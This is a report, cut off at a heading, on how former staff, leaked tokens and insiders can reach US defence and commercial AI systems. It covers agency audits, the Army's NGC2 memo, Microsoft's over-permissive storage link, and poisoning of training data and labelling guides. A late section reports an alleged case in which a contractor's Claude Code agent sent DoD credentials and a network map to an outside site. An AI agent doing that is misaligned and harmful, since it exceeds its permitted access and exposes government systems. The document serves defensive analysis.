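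Four audits found that agencies in the Department of Homeland Security did not remove access promptly. HSToday reported that 98 of 297 leavers in a statistical sample (33%) at the immigration agency USCIS still had network access when it should have ended. The disaster agency FEMA also failed to remove leavers' access promptly, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access* (2023). At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 159 of 190 leavers (84%) still had access after their last day, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023). The most recent audit, of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), found it slow to disable 20% of sampled employee accounts and 15% of contractor accounts, according to Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*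 (2026).

These percentages include both short and long delays. At ICE, only 25 of the 190 people (13%) still had access 45 days or more after leaving. A delay of a few hours is enough for someone like Muneeb Akhter, but the NCS and Illuminate cases required accounts that stayed active for weeks or years. Such accounts are much less common than the headline figures suggest. The samples also differ, so the lower figure at CBP is not evidence that the department has improved.

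The CBP audit also found that each of the agency's 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged service account to change passwords and take over other people's accounts. At the time, a former clerk's login that was never disabled could have been as dangerous as a former administrator's. CBP has since revoked the excess privileges, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*.

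Most leftover accounts probably go unused. Auditors checked 52 people who had left the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2025 and had been allowed to work on their own devices, and found 23 still enrolled in the personal-device programme. MeriTalk reported that the IRS removed them the day after the auditors alerted it, and provided evidence that none of the 23 had entered its network since leaving. That evidence is reassuring only about those 23 people. A large organisation has thousands of leavers, and a single misused account can be enough to cause a breach.

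Contractors are harder to count, which matters for defence AI because many of the people who label and process its data work for outside firms. In April 2023 the IRS listed 18,454 contractor employees as active, but about a tenth of them should have been removed because their contracts had ended. Of these, 13 still had network access, 12 of them to sensitive taxpayer files, the Washington Times (2024) reported. In nearly 300 other cases, auditors could not determine what access a former contractor had because the IRS could not find the person's identification number. The agency has since switched on a feature in its personnel system to help end contractors' access on time, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024).

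ICE relied on supervisors to ask for leavers' accounts to be closed. If a supervisor forgot, a program was supposed to detect accounts that nobody had used for some time. Such a check cannot find an account that an intruder uses every week, but a short time limit gives the intruder less time to start using it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Implement Cybersecurity Protections* (2023) recommended that several defence organisations disable accounts after no more than 35 days without use. Nagaraju's first known return came after 51 days, so such a rule would probably have locked him out if he was using his own account. If the team shared the login, his former colleagues would have kept it active.

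The DoD has known about the problem since at least 2016, when its inspector general listed accounts that had stayed open past their deadlines and blamed staff who did not follow existing policy, according to Nextgov's *IG Reminds DOD of Access Control Weakness* (2016). Both DoD findings concern idle accounts, some of which belong to current staff, so neither gives a rate for former staff.

The audits may also miss some of the most useful credentials because they mostly count network accounts. An auditor could find every former employee's account closed and still overlook a cloud key like the one at Illuminate.

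## Two reviews of Pentagon AI systems: the 2020 audit and the 2025 Army memo

The figures on leftover accounts at the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security come from ordinary office systems. Two official reviews have examined US military AI work. The DoD's inspector general published an audit of six AI projects in 2020, and an Army technology official wrote a memo in September 2025 about the prototype of a new battlefield command system. Neither review measured how many former staff kept access, but they examined controls, such as login checks and records of user activity, that affect how much harm an old account can do and whether anyone would notice.

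### How the auditors chose six projects

The Department of Defense Inspector General began its audit in April 2019 and soon found that nobody had a reliable list of the DoD's AI projects. An existing list had 456 entries, but some of those projects had ended. After asking each part of the department to check its entries, the auditors settled on 446. Staff also disagreed about what counted as AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager classed a missile project as AI, but the project's manager did not. The lack of a reliable list matters for offboarding because an organisation cannot check who has access to a project it doesn't know about.

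The auditors sorted the projects into six groups, shuffled each group in a spreadsheet and took the first suitable project from each. This gave them four military components (an Army intelligence directorate, a Marine Corps analytics directorate, a Navy information warfare centre and the Air Force Research Laboratory) and two contractors. One contractor worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which deals with weapons of mass destruction, and the other for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which runs prototyping projects. At each site the auditors interviewed project managers, system administrators and security officers, and tested controls. They compared the results with two lists of requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one for federal systems and one for contractors' systems.

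Six projects out of 446 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and the auditors did not calculate one. Still, all six had at least one weakness. If half of the DoD's AI projects had no such weaknesses, a random sample of six would consist entirely of flawed projects only about once in 64 tries. The weaknesses varied widely in seriousness, and the Navy site had only one, which the Navy disputed.

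### What they found at the six sites

The table gives the number of sites where the Department of Defense Inspector General found each weakness.

| Weakness | Military components (of 4) | Contractors (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication or strong passwords missing | 2 | 1 |
| No activity reports, or no regular review of them | 2 | 1 |
| Missing or slow session locks | 1 | 2 |
| No limit on failed login attempts | None reported | 2 |
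| Gaps in physical security | 3 | 2 |
| No scans for known software flaws | None reported | 1 |
| Incomplete virus scans | None reported | 1 |

DoD staff normally log in with a smart card and a PIN. Where a system cannot support that, DoD rules require passwords of at least 15 characters that mix letters, numbers and symbols. The Marine Corps site, the Air Force site and DTRA's contractor did not meet these requirements. This matters for offboarding because a security officer can collect a card on an employee's last day, but the employee can remember a password for years. DTRA told the auditors that the login gaps at its contractor involved a few machines used for machine-learning computations. Someone with an old password to those machines might have been able to tamper with a model directly.

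Session locks mainly protect against people inside the building, such as a colleague or visitor who sits down at an unlocked workstation. An administrator at SCO's contractor had set the machines to lock after 15 minutes but had never checked that they did. When the auditors tested them, they stayed unlocked for longer, and the contractor corrected the setting during the visit. Similarly, an account that an administrator believes is closed may still be open.

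Redactions in the public version hide most of the physical weaknesses, although a complaint about grainy images suggests that some of them concerned cameras. The public version describes one weakness in full. Staff at the Marine Corps site used smart cards to enter the server room, but the auditors found the master key unattended on a desk. Someone who borrowed or copied the key could have reached the servers without a working card, and the card reader would not have recorded the visit. The Marine Corps replied that an intruder would first have had to get into the secure facility that housed the room, and that staff lock the key in a safe when nobody is using it.

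### Why staff had left the gaps

The Marine Corps project's chief analyst told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the network faced no external or internal threats. The network had no connection to the internet, and the analyst trusted the people working on the project. The auditors answered that authorised staff could easily commit theft, sabotage or espionage.

The analyst was partly right. On an isolated network, a former employee cannot log in from home with an unrevoked password, as Kandula Nagaraju did at NCS, and a stranger cannot try a stolen key over the internet, as happened at Illuminate. But isolation does not protect against current staff, or against a former employee who can still get into the building. Trust in colleagues is even weaker protection, because it is normally based on how people behaved before they had a reason to do harm.

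Staff at other sites said their data was public. The Air Force project used public data on a non-DoD network, and its administrator saw no need for session locks because such information did not require protection. The Army project also used public data, and the Navy project was not yet using DoD data. The Army's research command complained that the auditors had first described its gaps as points to consider that would become findings only once the site handled classified data. The auditors replied that the project could use sensitive data later.

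Some projects also had few staff. The Marine Corps system had no full-time administrator. The Army project had the equivalent of five and a half full-time staff, plus another one and a half for system administration and security. On a team that small, the person responsible for reviewing the logs may also be someone whose activity they record.

The auditors traced the contractors' gaps to the offices that hired them, which had not checked whether the contractors met NIST's requirements, either before awarding the contract or during the work. It was also unclear who should have checked. DTRA argued that programme managers should do it because contracting officers lack the technical knowledge. SCO pointed out that it did not award contracts, because an Interior Department office had signed the agreement with its contractor, under a type of deal outside the standard federal purchasing rules.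 Newer contract rules for defence suppliers are meant to make such checks routine. Confusion over responsibility could also delay offboarding, since a contractor's employee may leave without anyone in government being sure who is supposed to find out.

### Whether former staff still had access

The audit did not test whether the six sites removed the accounts of people who had left. None of its published findings or recommendations covers this, although there is a small chance that a related detail was redacted.

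The auditors came closest to testing for unrevoked credentials at the Marine Corps site, where they compared the system's own list of users with the list of authorised users and the project's staff roster. Everyone who had used the network was authorised, and their privileges matched their jobs. The auditors did this to make sure the user list was reliable enough for their other tests, but the method is close to the one that found former staff's accounts at other agencies. If the roster was up to date, the check would have revealed a leaver who had logged in with their own account, but not one who had used someone else's password. The auditors did not report the same comparison for the other five sites.

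The recommendations also covered idle sessions but not idle accounts, which the inspector general's office took up in its 2023 audit.

### A concern with theft more than tampering

The Department of Defense Inspector General warned in the official summary that intruders could steal information about some of the country's most valuable AI technologies, and that its disclosure could endanger troops and help adversaries. The full audit briefly mentions sabotage and server tampering, but does not discuss the possibility that someone could change training data so that a model learns something false.

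This emphasis affected how people at the sites judged their risks. With theft in mind, the Air Force administrator reasoned that public data needs little protection, although a wrong label does the same damage on a public photograph as on a secret one. An Army engineer told the auditors that it was hard to know when public information used to develop AI becomes DoD data that needs protection. That is a difficult question when the concern is secrecy, but to preserve its integrity, the data needs protection as soon as it is used to train a model that soldiers will rely on.

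Two of the replies came closer to addressing tampering than the audit did. The Navy rated the possible harm from unauthorised changes to its systems as "moderate", the same as for disclosure. The director of the Army's AI task force asked for protections against weaknesses specific to AI systems, and suggested developing them with NIST. The auditors agreed that the DoD needed overarching guidance, but said that a security classification guide should address the director's concerns. Such a guide helps staff decide which information to keep secret, but does not stop anyone from altering it.

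### What happened to the recommendations

The audit produced 34 recommendations, counting each one separately for every organisation that received it. When the Department of Defense Inspector General published them in June 2020, three were closed, 23 had an agreed plan and eight were disputed or unanswered. The Navy had objected to the finding on physical security but had not responded to its five recommendations.

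Three recommendations were still open in October 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (OIG). They concern multifactor authentication and strong passwords, monitoring for unusual activity, and the security of server rooms and their keys. The public list doesn't name the service responsible, but the Marine Corps is the most likely candidate because it was the only service whose outstanding recommendations in 2020 were exactly those three.

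A recommendation can stay open after the weakness has been fixed. The Marine Corps told the auditors in 2020 that it was already enforcing strong passwords on the isolated network and checking the servers daily. The auditors wanted documents to confirm this, such as monitoring notes. The delay may therefore be mostly paperwork, though more than five years is a long time to produce those documents.

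A closed recommendation also does not mean that the problem is gone from the rest of a service. In 2020 the Army agreed to monitor user activity at the site and cited a regulation that already required commanders to do so. That recommendation appears to have been closed. In 2025 an Army official found that a much larger system, built by other companies under another contract, kept no record of what its users did.

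### Later findings by the inspector general

DoD OIG returned to AI governance in November 2024 with *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). The office it evaluated had taken over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was responsible for DoD-wide AI policy at the time of the 2020 audit. The evaluation found that the office was working on strategy and policy but that effective governance still required action. It covered only those subjects and left the office's buying and development of AI products for a possible later evaluation, so it provides no evidence on whether AI projects had improved their access controls.

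The 2020 findings on contractors resembled those of a 2019 audit of contractors' networks, which the Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General summarised in the AI audit. The 2019 audit found that companies did not consistently apply the required controls, and that DoD offices neither verified those controls nor tracked which contractors held sensitive unclassified information. Without a record of those contractors, the DoD would struggle to know which companies to ask about the access of someone who has left.

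There is also direct evidence of late access removal, though it comes from financial systems, not AI. According to a Federal News Network (2025) article sponsored by Okta, which sells login software, the inspector general found in the 2024 financial audit that the DoD lacked the controls to ensure "timely access removal". In November 2024 the DoD's chief information officer ordered financial systems to connect to a central login service by the end of fiscal 2025 and to automate account setup by the end of 2026. If the automation also closes accounts when personnel records change, removal would no longer depend on a supervisor remembering to do it. It would still miss keys and tokens that the central service did not issue.

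### The Army's memo on its battlefield command system

The Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to bring data from sensors, weapons, vehicles and supply systems onto one network, so that commanders can decide faster. In July 2025 it gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $99.6 million agreement to build a prototype (Taylor, 2025, *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army*). Anduril's partners included Microsoft, the data-analytics company Palantir and several smaller firms. The 4th Infantry Division was to test the system. Like SCO's contractor in the 2020 audit, Anduril worked under an "other transaction" agreement, which can be faster than an ordinary contract.

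On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo on the security of the NGC2 prototype, which Chiulli was responsible for authorising. Chiulli described "critical deficiencies" in basic security controls and a rush to add capabilities without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The memo listed insider threats, outside attacks and data leaks among the resulting dangers.

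The first problem was that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or need, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carried a Reuters report on the memo. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* reports that the prototype lacked role-based access control. Even a junior employee's old account could therefore have been dangerous, as at Customs and Border Protection.

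The system also kept no log of what users did, and it hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. BNN Bloomberg reported that one of these applications had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment. Many of those awaiting assessment may have been harmless, because scanning tools often flag harmless code. But an intruder can use a real flaw to get in without any employee's credential, so revoking every former employee's account would not have prevented such an intrusion. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the platform as a "very high risk".

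The public excerpts describe users seeing and misusing data. They do not make clear whether ordinary users could also change or delete it, the access that matters most for poisoning. A platform without role-based limits may not have carefully separated read access from write access.

NGC2 is a command system, and none of the reporting on the memo concerns training data. The connection to training is an inference from how the Army plans to use the data. That autumn, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, described gathering scattered data in one place and applying AI to it, according to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. If developers train models on records from such a store, the models will also learn from any false records among them.

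### Why missing logs matter when someone uses an old account

Suppose an engineer at one of the partner companies leaves in August, the company forgets to tell the Army, and an administrator finds the engineer's account still open in October. The administrator can disable the account in a minute, but it is harder to find out whether anyone used it after the engineer left and, if so, what they changed.

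With a good log, the administrator can search for entries under the account's name from the departure date onward. If there are none, the administrator probably doesn't need to investigate further. If there are entries, they show which files to compare with a backup and how old that backup must be. Without records, the IRS could not have shown that 23 former employees had not entered its network. Login records also helped the police find Nagaraju.

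The lack of access limits and the lack of logs make each other worse. Without a log, the Army could not tell whether a stranger had used the account, so it would have to treat everything the account could change as suspect from August onwards. On a system where every account can reach everything, that could mean all of its data.

Engineers also cannot recover activity that was never logged. If they switched logging on in late September, nobody could reconstruct what users had done in August. The prototype was only weeks old at the time of the memo, so the gap in its records was probably short.

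Logs help only if people read them, and Illuminate's alerts went unread. At SCO's contractor in 2019, a director reviewed new employees' activity every quarter, so people who were about to leave or had already left would have received less attention than new arrivals.

### How the companies and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development, BNN Bloomberg reported. A Palantir spokesperson said no vulnerabilities had been found in Palantir's platform. The finding about access concerned the combined system, so Palantir's statement may well be true without addressing it. A system can give every user too much access even if each company's code is free of flaws. Palantir's shares fell by more than 7% on the day of the report.

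Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, presented the memo as a sign that the process worked. According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), Garciga said the review had helped the Army and the vendor find and reduce the risks quickly. In an interview in early October, he said many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and perhaps one application still had vulnerabilities, The Sunday Guardian reported. The Army tested the prototype as scheduled on 15 September, ten days after the memo, according to dev.ua.

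Early prototypes normally have security gaps, and it is better for an official to find them before thousands of soldiers depend on the system. But the replies leave out how the Army limited users' access, when logging began and whether anyone outside the programme tested the fixes. Ten days is enough to switch on logging and introduce a few broad roles. Labelling data so that the system can control who may see each item takes much longer, and that autumn GovCIO reported that Rey was still asking how the Army could do it.

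The case for speed is also serious. Anduril says that in an exercise at Fort Carson in September 2025, howitzer crews using the new software could fire within seconds, while crews on the old system struggled with delays. Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, argued that the greatest danger to national defence was moving too slowly, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). But basic access controls need not take much time if developers build them in from the start. By Garciga's account, most of the repairs took days or weeks.

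### The system in 2026

NGC2 has grown quickly since the memo. The Washington Times reported in December 2025 that Congress had considered withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, the shared software through which applications exchange data. Palantir and the data company Raft supply parts of it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril's software will carry AI models as well as data, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*.

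About 10,000 soldiers then used the system during a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July. The division's commander called it "ready, but not done". DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that hardware overheated, connections dropped and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed.

By then the Army was describing much stronger security. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that officials said each one went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it. Officials had turned away vendors who could not meet the requirements. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. These measures directly address the memo's finding on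 unassessed software. They show that the Army can now see what applications are doing, which is not quite the same as having a record of what each user did.

The Army also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Axios reported that commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. A single login should make offboarding easier, because an administrator has one account to disable instead of dozens. But an open session on a lost tablet may give access to more than one application, so administrators need to be able to end sessions remotely.

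On 30 September 2026, Anduril won a five-year contract to extend NGC2. It starts with $162.8 million for I Corps, which covers the Pacific, and could grow to $1.8 billion. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, also reported that III Armored Corps in Texas had begun to receive the basic layers. Units in the Pacific may be thousands of miles apart and lose their connections for long periods, which makes access harder to revoke than on most office networks. A disconnected server will not receive notice that headquarters has disabled an account, so it may keep accepting the old credential until the link returns. Credentials that expire quickly would limit the danger, but they could also lock out soldiers who cannot reach headquarters to renew them.

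More companies are joining. In October the Army announced $93.6 million in awards to nine companies that will build applications for NGC2 (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Their engineers will probably need accounts to develop and update the software, and the Army will depend on each company to report promptly when an engineer leaves.

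## Links, tokens and shared logins that work for whoever holds them

When an engineer leaves one of the companies building software for NGC2, the Army can disable the engineer's account. But a link, token or shared password that the engineer knew may keep working, because the system accepts it from anyone who has it, including former employees and thieves. Most of the documented cases come from commercial AI development and civilian government. One concerns a DoD network, and the company involved denies it.

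### What the system checks

Disabling an account blocks logins that depend on the organisation's directory, but a system that accepts bearer tokens often does not consult the directory. A program sends the token with its request, and the receiving system checks whether the token is genuine, whether it has expired and what it permits.

Some systems keep a list of the tokens they have issued. An administrator can see who created each token and delete one without affecting the others. If the system is connected to the directory, it can also delete a person's tokens when their account closes.

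Other systems keep no list and write the terms of access into the token. Suppose a link lets its holder read and change a folder of vehicle images until 31 December. The software that creates the link computes a short code from those terms and the storage account's secret key, then adds the code to the link. When someone opens the link, the storage service repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and grants access if the codes match and the date has not passed. Someone who changes the date in the link cannot compute the matching code without the key, so the altered link fails.

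Signing a link with a secret key prevents forgery, but it leaves the administrator with no entry to delete to revoke the link. The link normally works until it expires or someone replaces the key, and replacing the key also disables every other link made with it. An administrator who wants to cut off one former employee may therefore have to interrupt everyone else's work.

Many document services have a setting that lets anyone with a document's web address open it. The address is too long to guess, but people paste it into emails, chats and instructions. While the setting is on, a former colleague who saved the address can still open the document without logging in, even after being removed from the list of named readers.

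### Microsoft's link to 38 terabytes of private data

In July 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft published code and image-recognition models on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their instructions included a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which carries its own terms, as described above. The security firm Wiz found the problem and reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token opened the whole storage account, not just the models. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

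Microsoft (2023) described the two as former employees, so a stranger with the link could have collected credentials of people who had left the company. Neither company disclosed whether any of those credentials still worked.

The token gave "full control", so its holder could overwrite and delete files as well as read them. Wiz warned that an intruder could have put malicious code into the models, because files in their format can run code when loaded. Other researchers would then have downloaded the altered models from a page they trusted. Microsoft called the token overly permissive but discussed only what outsiders could have seen, without mentioning write access. Neither company reported that anyone had altered a file. The published material appears to have been mainly models and code, so the case is better evidence about the security of finished models than about training data.

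The original token had an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October someone changed the date in the published link to 6 October 2051. Most likely, the download had stopped working and a researcher wanted to fix it permanently. Expiry had worked as intended, and without the renewal the exposure would have ended after less than 15 months.

Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. If the first token was as permissive as the second, the account had been open for almost three years. It could have stayed open for another 28 years. Microsoft finished its investigation in August and concluded that the exposure had posed no risk to customers.

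Microsoft scans its public code for leaked credentials. The scan had already found this link, but the result was wrongly recorded as a false alarm. The company has since corrected the fault and extended the scan to tokens that last too long or grant too much access.

### Why organisations lose track of these credentials

Microsoft had no central register where anyone could look up the token. Wiz explains that the user's browser creates this type of token, so Azure records no event, and the storage account still looks private when an administrator inspects it. Administrators can pay to log requests to each account, but the log shows only tokens that someone has used, so a former employee's unused link would not appear in it.

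A leaked key can keep working after someone reports it. In March 2025 GitGuardian, a firm that searches public code for credentials, warned an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI about a key the employee had published. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted the company's security team. Anyone with the key could send questions to at least 60 private models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX or Tesla. There is no evidence that the key let outsiders change the training data. The first warning went only to the employee, so perhaps nobody would have read it if that person had left xAI.

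That July, a US government employee published another xAI key. It worked with more than four dozen models, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

A contractor for CISA made a similar mistake on a larger scale, keeping work files in a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA" from November 2025. The files included passwords for dozens of internal systems and administrator keys to three government cloud accounts. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who examined the leak, suspected that the contractor was using the repository to copy files between a work laptop and a home computer. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the contractor had switched off the GitHub feature that normally blocks users from publishing such secrets.

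The repository went offline in May 2026, soon after CISA learned of it, but the cloud keys worked for another 48 hours. Anyone who had already copied the keys could still use them during that time. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

The leak also included credentials for the store of software packages from which CISA builds its programs. Caturegli pointed out that an intruder who altered a package there could get malicious code into every program later built from it. An altered archive of training data can similarly spread its errors to models trained on it.

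### Replacing a key without leaving the old one working

Organisations limit the life of a long-lasting key by rotating it, which means issuing a new key, giving it to the programs that need it and disabling the old one. Both keys usually work for a time so that nothing breaks during the change. Rotation fails if someone forgets to disable the old key or does not know about every copy of it.

Replacing a credential also fails if the next one is easy to guess. Many of the passwords in the CISA leak consisted of a system's name followed by the current year. Changing such a password every January would not keep out a former colleague who knew the pattern.

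In late February 2026, intruders stole a privileged token from Aqua Security, the company behind the widely used security scanner Trivy. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, according to Aqua Security's own timeline. On 19 March the intruders used credentials that still worked to publish malicious versions of Trivy's software. Aqua later wrote that the rotation "wasn't atomic", as Trend Micro quotes it, meaning that the credentials did not all change at once. The intruders may have been able to read new tokens while they still held old ones. A period when both old and new credentials work is convenient in a routine rotation, but after a theft it gives the thief time to obtain the replacements. The team then has to revoke the old credentials before it issues new ones, even if some programs stop working for a few hours.

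Trend Micro connects the failed rotation to a later attack on LiteLLM, free software that helps programs use AI models from different companies. The attack spread through LiteLLM to a firm that handles training data.

### What data-labelling firms hold

Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, hires people to produce and check training data for AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A breach at the company became public in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients train their models, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. The data on workers included biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Screenshots can contain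 credentials, such as a private link the worker had open.

The hackers claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data, but Mercor had not confirmed this. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* treats only three facts as established: the attack came through LiteLLM, Mercor contained it, and at least one major client paused its work. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims as speculative, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

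Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a data-labelling firm that also works for the DoD, managed work for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. Reporters could read thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of them marked confidential. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Business Insider reported no sign of a breach. The clients it named were commercial, so its findings are not evidence that DoD documents were open.

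Edit access matters most when a document tells labellers how to do their work. Suppose a guide for labelling drone video says to mark pickup trucks as "truck", and a former employee with an old link changes this to "car". Dozens of honest labellers would then enter the wrong label through their own accounts. The labelling log would show only authorised people doing their jobs, and the cause would be in a document that the team may not count as training data. There is no evidence that this happened at Scale. But a team that carefully protects its image archive can easily overlook the instructions, even though tampering with either can change what a model learns.

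### The allegation about a DoD network

WIRED reported, based on unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor gave login details for a DoD system to a personal account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Constantin (2026) writes in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* that the agent appears to have sent those login details, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Several intelligence agencies use the DoD system, which holds sensitive but unclassified information.

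Accenture says that the allegations are without merit and that it met its legal and contractual obligations. It cites an independent investigation but did not identify who carried it out. International Business Times UK noted that Accenture also did not clarify whether it was denying that the agent had been connected and had sent the data, or only that this was wrongdoing. The DoD told WIRED that it does not comment on its networks. Because the sources are anonymous and the denial is broad, outsiders cannot determine what happened.

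NIST had flagged the website as high risk because a flaw could help attackers steal credentials, but there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it in this case. WIRED also found no sign that hackers had entered a classified system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*.

If the sources are right, disabling the contractor's account would have made that login useless, but some of the other passwords may have belonged to shared or service accounts. Administrators would have had to find out what each of those passwords opened and change them all. They would also have had to review the code the agent had saved, since it had write access for about two months. Tools often go through tests on this unclassified network before they move to classified ones, so a bad change could reach networks that the stolen password didn't open.

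### Remedies

The simplest protection against a forgotten credential is an early expiry date. Even if nobody remembers that the credential exists, it is useless after that date to anyone who finds it in an old backup. Microsoft advises that SAS links last no more than an hour. Azure also offers a type of SAS link that lasts at most seven days and is tied to its creator's identity.

A one-hour limit is too short for a public download page, and people who find it inconvenient may choose an expiry date as distant as 2051 instead. For public files, Wiz recommends a separate storage account that contains nothing private. Separate storage would have protected the employee backups at Microsoft regardless of the link's expiry date. If the public link had also been read-only, outsiders could not have used it to alter the models.

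Programs that run for days need a way to get new tokens automatically, which moves the risk to the service that issues them. If a nightly script runs under a former engineer's name and the service keeps renewing its token, the script can keep its access for years, even if each token expires after an hour. The service has to check at each renewal that the person or program still has a right to the data.

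An inventory helps administrators find credentials that have not expired. It should record what each credential opens, which programs use it, when it expires and who owns it. The owner should be a named person, with a team as backup, so that a warning like GitGuardian's still reaches someone after that person leaves. On an engineer's last day, an administrator can search the inventory for credentials under their name.

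Any inventory a team compiles afterwards will omit some credentials. Azure cannot list the SAS tokens that people generate themselves, so the team has to prevent people from creating them or require a type that depends on a policy stored on the server. An administrator can revoke tokens of that type by changing the policy, without replacing the key for everyone. Scanning code and documents for leaked keys can catch some of the rest, if somebody checks the results properly.

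Automatic rotation replaces keys on a schedule, so it works even if the right office is never told that someone has left. It can also reveal unrecorded programs that have a copy of the key, because they stop working after a rotation. Teams will want to avoid rotating keys during a long training run, when such a failure would be most disruptive. Rotation offers no protection if the new key goes into a notebook or shared folder that the former employee can still open.

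Read-only access by default matters most for preventing data poisoning. In the attacks on training systems that Hawkins describes, read-only permissions were enough to copy a model, but altering a stored model required write access. Most people and programs that use a training archive only need to read it. The program that trains the model, for example, doesn't need to change the original images, so a stolen copy of its token should not let anyone alter them. A team can then limit write access to the few programs that add new clips and labels, and watch those more closely. The protection is weaker if the readable files contain other credentials, as the backups at Microsoft did, because a reader may find one that allows changes.

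If a credential with write access leaks, the team also has to check for unauthorised changes. After a separate breach at Accenture in July 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Accenture Confirms Breach After Hacker Claims 35GB Data Theft* advised companies to confirm that nobody had altered their storage accounts or the systems that build and release their software. In a case like Microsoft's, the team would have to compare its files with a clean copy almost three years old.

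## ByteDance: an intern accused of sabotaging model training

Someone with access to a training system can damage a model by changing the training code, stopping jobs or altering saved models, all without touching its data. The best-known accusation of this kind is against Tian Keyu, a former intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and sued him that November. He admits stopping another intern's programs but denies most of the other accusations.

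Tian still worked at ByteDance at the time, so the case does not involve an unrevoked credential. ByteDance is also a commercial firm, and the alleged aim was to disrupt training, not to hide a backdoor in a model. The case is still useful because it provides an unusually detailed public account of how a colleague might interfere with training and why a team might not notice.

### What ByteDance said and what others added

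Tian had worked in ByteDance's commercial technology team since 2021. In a notice to all staff on 5 November 2024, the company said that he had been unhappy with how the team shared out its resources and so had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training jobs, according to 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The scarce resource was time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform most of the computation in training.

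By then, rumours had been circulating for weeks. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes social media posts from October that put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called both that figure and a claim that 8,000 GPUs were involved "seriously exaggerated", and said the intern had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. The company later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Since claimants rarely ask for less than they think they lost, the real damage was probably well below the rumoured amount.

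Press reports also alleged more than the company did. Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* describes an alleged attack on infrastructure for training large language models, but Tian's former colleagues name projects that produce images and video. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* lists reversed training steps, altered model weights and saved models that gave unauthorised access. It attributes these details to an internal investigation cited in other media. ByteDance's notice mentions only that Tian wrote and altered code.

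### The lawsuit

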